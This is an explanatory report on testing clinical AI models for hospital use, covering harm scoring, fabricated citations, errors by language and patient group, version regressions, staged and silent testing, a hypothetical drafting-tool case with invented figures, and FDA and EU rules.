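A panel will catch most harmful recommendations only if one grader's warning is enough to trigger a review. If three graders each independently notice half of the harmful answers, requiring a majority would still miss half of them.

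Harm scoring misses failures to ask for information because the NOHARM team picked cases that already had enough detail. Automated tests can catch these failures if the model has to hold a conversation. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from hospital records and had 12 models question them. A second model then checked the consultations for a fixed list of faults. Nearly all the models failed to follow up unclear answers in more than 90% of consultations.

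Silent running misses instability because each request arrives only once, in one wording. Instability matters even in accurate models. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked models two versions of each question about breast cancer patients' records. The best model gave answers with the same meaning 97.3% of the time, but in 0.96% of responses, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.

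### Fabricated citations

Panels often miss invented references because graders seldom look them up. In the Israeli hospital study, o1's many invented citations did not lower its ratings. Harm scoring misses them entirely because it rates only actions a doctor could take.

Even if a tool rarely invents citations, many of its replies can contain an invented one. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per reply. If a tool gave that many in every reply, and each had an independent 1% chance of being invented, about 28% of its replies (1 − 0.99³³) would contain at least one invented citation.

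A hospital should therefore check references separately. Software can look up whether each one exists, but a person has to read a sample of the sources to see whether they support the claims. Graders also need the patient's record to catch invented facts in a draft, such as a scan the patient never had.

### Errors in one group of patients

An average can hide a failure that affects only a few patients. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with two bilingual medical experts reviewing every translation. Average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in English and 61% of the time in Zulu. If 5% of a hospital's questions are in Zulu and the rest are in English, the model's overall accuracy is 88.6%, less than two points below its accuracy in English.

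The five strongest commercial models in the study had much smaller gaps, and were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. Hospitals that have to run open models on their own computers face larger drops in accuracy, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to which model to avoid. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 65.0% with a gap of 26.8 points, while Gemma-3-27B averaged 65.3% with a gap of 9.7 points.

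Relying on software to translate an English test is risky. When the experts corrected the machine translations, accuracy on the Zulu questions changed by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

To check whether a patient's sex or race affects the advice, a tester can resubmit the same local cases with only that detail changed, as the MedGuard team did, and ask clinicians whether each change in the advice has a medical reason. If a change has no medical reason, adding an instruction to the prompt probably won't be enough to fix it. UVA Research News reports that instructions emphasising safe behaviour produced limited and inconsistent improvements on MedGuard.

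### Changes between versions

A new version of a model can improve on one skill and get worse at another. Niu and colleagues tested older and newer models from four developers and scored each skill out of 5.

| Model | Diagnosis | Information coverage | Handling of unclear answers | Weighted average of all eight skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.75 | 3.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 2.48 | 3.22 | 3.76 |
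| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 2.63 | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.04 | 2.85 | 2.61 | 3.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.73 | 2.08 | 2.84 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.99 | 2.98 | 2.76 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 2.53 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.87 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

All four newer models were better at diagnosis, but only GPT-5.5 got better at handling unclear answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered less of the relevant information than their predecessors, while the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models covered more. GPT-5.5 left out the past medical history in 92.8% of consultations, compared with 87.1% for GPT-5. Claude's average stayed the same even though its score for handling unclear answers fell by 0.61, so a hospital that compared only the averages would have missed the decline. The patients were simulated from intensive care records and a model did the scoring, so the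 exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

A hospital's own engineers can also change a model without changing its name. They may store its numbers with less precision, a technique called quantisation, to fit a large model onto cheaper hardware. In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at its usual 16-bit precision, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit result is unexpected, because that version keeps more of the original than the 4-bit version does. For nine of the 14 models, the 8-bit version stayed closer to the original's accuracy than the 4-bit version did. The five exceptions were all versions of Llama, so the fault probably lay in how the compression handled some models of that family. A hospital should rerun its tests after any such change, even one that engineers expect to be harmless.

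### From cheap tests to costly ones

The cheapest tests should come first, so that hospitals don't pay for further tests on models that fail them. A panel costs $9,000 per model, so a hospital that drops four of its six candidates before the panel saves $36,000.

| Step | What the hospital does | Main cost | What should stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exam questions | Runs a public set | Under $100 | A score far below the other candidates', such as 67% against 94% |
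| 2. Rubrics and harm scoring | Runs public cases, reworded cases and cases with a fact missing | Clinicians' time to read every answer flagged as severe | More confirmed severe errors than the hospital's limit, or a habit of answering without the missing fact |
| 3. Expert panel | Has blinded specialists rate the harm in answers to local cases, and checks references | About $9,000 per model | A severe error rate above the limit, overall or in one department, or repeated invented references |
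| 4. Silent running | Stores answers to live requests where treating staff can't see them | Several weeks, and clinicians' reading time | More severe errors than the staff make, or a cluster of errors that the hospital can't block |
| 5. Study with users | Compares clinicians' work with and without the model | Many clinicians' time | More severe errors with the model than without it |
| 6. Limited launch | Starts in one department and repeats a fixed set of questions every week | Continuing staff time | A new severe error, or an unexplained change in the advice |

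The hospital should write down its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to set them just above its favourite model's scores. It should also not average the scores from different steps, because a high exam score does not make up for dangerous omissions.

A rule that stops a model after a single severe error would have eliminated every system in the July NOHARM results, where even the best had severe errors in 2.9% of cases. Doctors make such errors too, so the fairer limit is the rate among the staff who now do the work. A single severe error still deserves investigation, and the tester can submit the same question ten times in different words. If the model makes the error only once, it belongs in the overall rate, but nine times would mean the model is reliably dangerous on that topic, and the hospital should block the topic or drop the model.

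The order has exceptions. A hospital that considers only leading models can skip the exam step, since all of them would pass. A hospital that already has access to a product can start silent running while the panel is still grading, because the advice doesn't reach patients.

### How to run a model silently

Silent running tests the whole product on the requests staff really send, including the badly worded ones. The hospital keeps the model at one version and gives it each request with exactly the parts of the record it would receive in use. The treating staff work as usual. Afterwards, reviewers compare the model's advice with the staff's, reading every case where only one includes an important action, plus a random sample of the rest.

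When the model and the doctor disagree, either one may be wrong, or both plans may be reasonable. Reviewers should therefore judge the two plans without knowing which came from the model. If they find that the doctor missed something dangerous, they have to tell the doctor, even though the trial is then no longer silent for that patient. They should also read the cases within days, because finding a missed cancer after three months would be too late to help the patient.

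If the model is good, a silent run also delays its help to patients. The hospital should set an end date in advance, preferably one that falls before the supplier's next update.

Penda's published results show why a silent run needs a comparison group. At first, unresolved red alerts were about as common among clinicians who could see the alerts as among those who couldn't, so Penda learned that showing them changed little. With only the silent group, Penda would have known how often the tool raised alerts, but not that clinicians who saw them were ignoring them.

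The Finnish study is a useful example of local testing at an earlier step. Saukkoriipi and colleagues used real patient records in the hospital's language, ran the models offline, and had clinicians assess how serious the best model's errors were. They found clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers. They also reported accuracy by question type. Accuracy on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% between models, a difference that a public benchmark is unlikely to show.

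### A hospital that wants draft replies

Each week, specialists at a hypothetical hospital answer 60 written requests for advice from family doctors. The hospital wants a model to draft the replies for the specialists to edit, and it has three candidates.

In one request, the 78-year-old woman has now had three bladder infections in a year, and her doctor asks which antibiotic would best prevent another. Her record also shows that two urine tests taken after the infections had cleared still found blood, which can be a sign of bladder cancer.

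Model A clearly compares the antibiotics and accounts for the patient's kidneys and potassium, but doesn't mention the blood. Model B's advice on antibiotics is just as sound but harder to follow, and it ends by recommending a referral to find the source of the blood.

The hospital tests the models on 100 past requests. The harm scoring also includes the replies its specialists sent at the time. All the results are invented.

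| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 96% | 95% | 67% | Not tested |
| Times the panel preferred the reply | 58 | 30 | Dropped | Not tested |
| Replies with a severe harmful recommendation | 1 | 1 | Dropped | 1 |
| Replies with a severe omission | 11 | 3 | Dropped | 5 |

Model A comes first on the exam and on preference, with 12 ties in the preference comparison. A hospital that used only these two tests would buy it. Careful graders could have produced the same preference result. Even if they had noticed all 11 of A's severe omissions and chosen B every time, A could still have won 58 of the other 89 comparisons by writing better replies. Asking graders to look only for dangerous statements wouldn't have helped, because the two models make them equally often.

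Specialists can detect the omissions if they list the vital actions for each request before they see any draft. With these omissions counted, model A has a severe error in 12 replies and model B in 4, assuming that no reply contains both kinds of error. If both models failed on the same two requests, A alone failed on ten and B alone on two. McNemar's test then gives p = 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

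Even if specialists read every draft from model A, they would have to repair 55% of its severe omissions ((11 − 5) / 11) to match the 5% rate in replies they write without help. In the review of Penda's visits from 2024, clinicians left potentially harmful advice at least partly in place in 58% of cases. If specialists left the same share of A's omissions unrepaired, 6.4% of final replies would contain a severe omission. For model B, the figure would be 1.7%. Specialists working in their own field might repair more than Penda's clinicians did, but A's better writing is a weak reason to take the risk.

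Model B then runs silently for ten weeks on 600 requests. Reviewers find 18 severe omissions, or 3%, the same rate as before. But 12 come from the 60 requests from one group of practices, whose doctors attach test results as scanned pages that the product can't read. The rate is 20% for those practices and 1.1% for everyone else. The earlier test missed this because hospital staff had typed out the results for its 100 cases. The hospital can exclude requests with scanned pages until the supplier fixes the fault, then run the product silently on such requests again.

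In the last test before launch, specialists answer past requests with and without B's drafts, and some of the drafts have a vital action removed. If specialists leave out more vital actions with the drafts than without them, the hospital should stop the launch, however good the drafts are on their own. It might then try showing specialists a list of abnormal results before the draft.

### What the FDA requires

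American law excludes some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exclusion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

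- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The hospital's drafting tool could meet these criteria if it handles only text and gives its reasons. It would fail the first criterion if it interpreted a photograph attached to a question about a rash. It might fail the fourth if the hospital used it for emergencies, because the FDA doubts that doctors can review the reasoning when a decision is time-critical. The agency doesn't say exactly which decisions are time-critical. It no longer intends to enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically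 appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Software that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review before launch, so the agency requires none of the six tests for it. This exemption relies on doctors to check the software's reasoning, but a doctor who can check it may not do so, and studies with users suggest that people often miss a model's mistakes. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance does not mention AI. Makers of chatbots for clinicians therefore have to work out how the criteria apply to them.

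In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on stricter testing of generative AI that counts as a medical device. The agency states that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, neither proposes nor implements any change in policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests that developers first run benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which could include silent running ("shadow deployment"), grading by clinicians or a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

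Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives more detail, though the company sells help with FDA applications. Developers would test the finished product rather than the bare model, and excessive refusals would count as failures. Graders, including language models, would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer, so an OpenAI model could not grade a product built on another OpenAI model.

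The paper leaves open how many cases a developer needs. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade, arguing that studies before launch test one frozen version and can bankrupt small companies. The argument has some merit, since no affordable panel can rule out very rare errors. But monitoring finds those errors after patients have been exposed to them. A longer silent run could find many of them beforehand, so regulators would do well to ask for one before accepting the trade.

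Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That is reasonable for exam questions, rubrics and harm scoring, which every buyer would otherwise have to repeat. But a maker can't easily discover that one group of practices sends scanned pages, so hospitals will still need to do some local testing.

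### What the EU requires

In the EU, software that its maker intends for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and most such software needs certification by an independent body before sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to a European Parliament summary.

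Unless the law changes again, medical devices will then have to meet both sets of rules, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) explains. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, warned in September 2026 against removing medical devices from the AI Act, as *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports. The association's members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements.

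The device rules still apply during the delay. A European hospital that buys a drafting tool before 2028 should ask for the tool's certificate and check that the certified purpose covers drafting advice about individual patients. If the supplier sells the tool only as a general writing assistant, possibly nobody has assessed whether its medical advice is safe.
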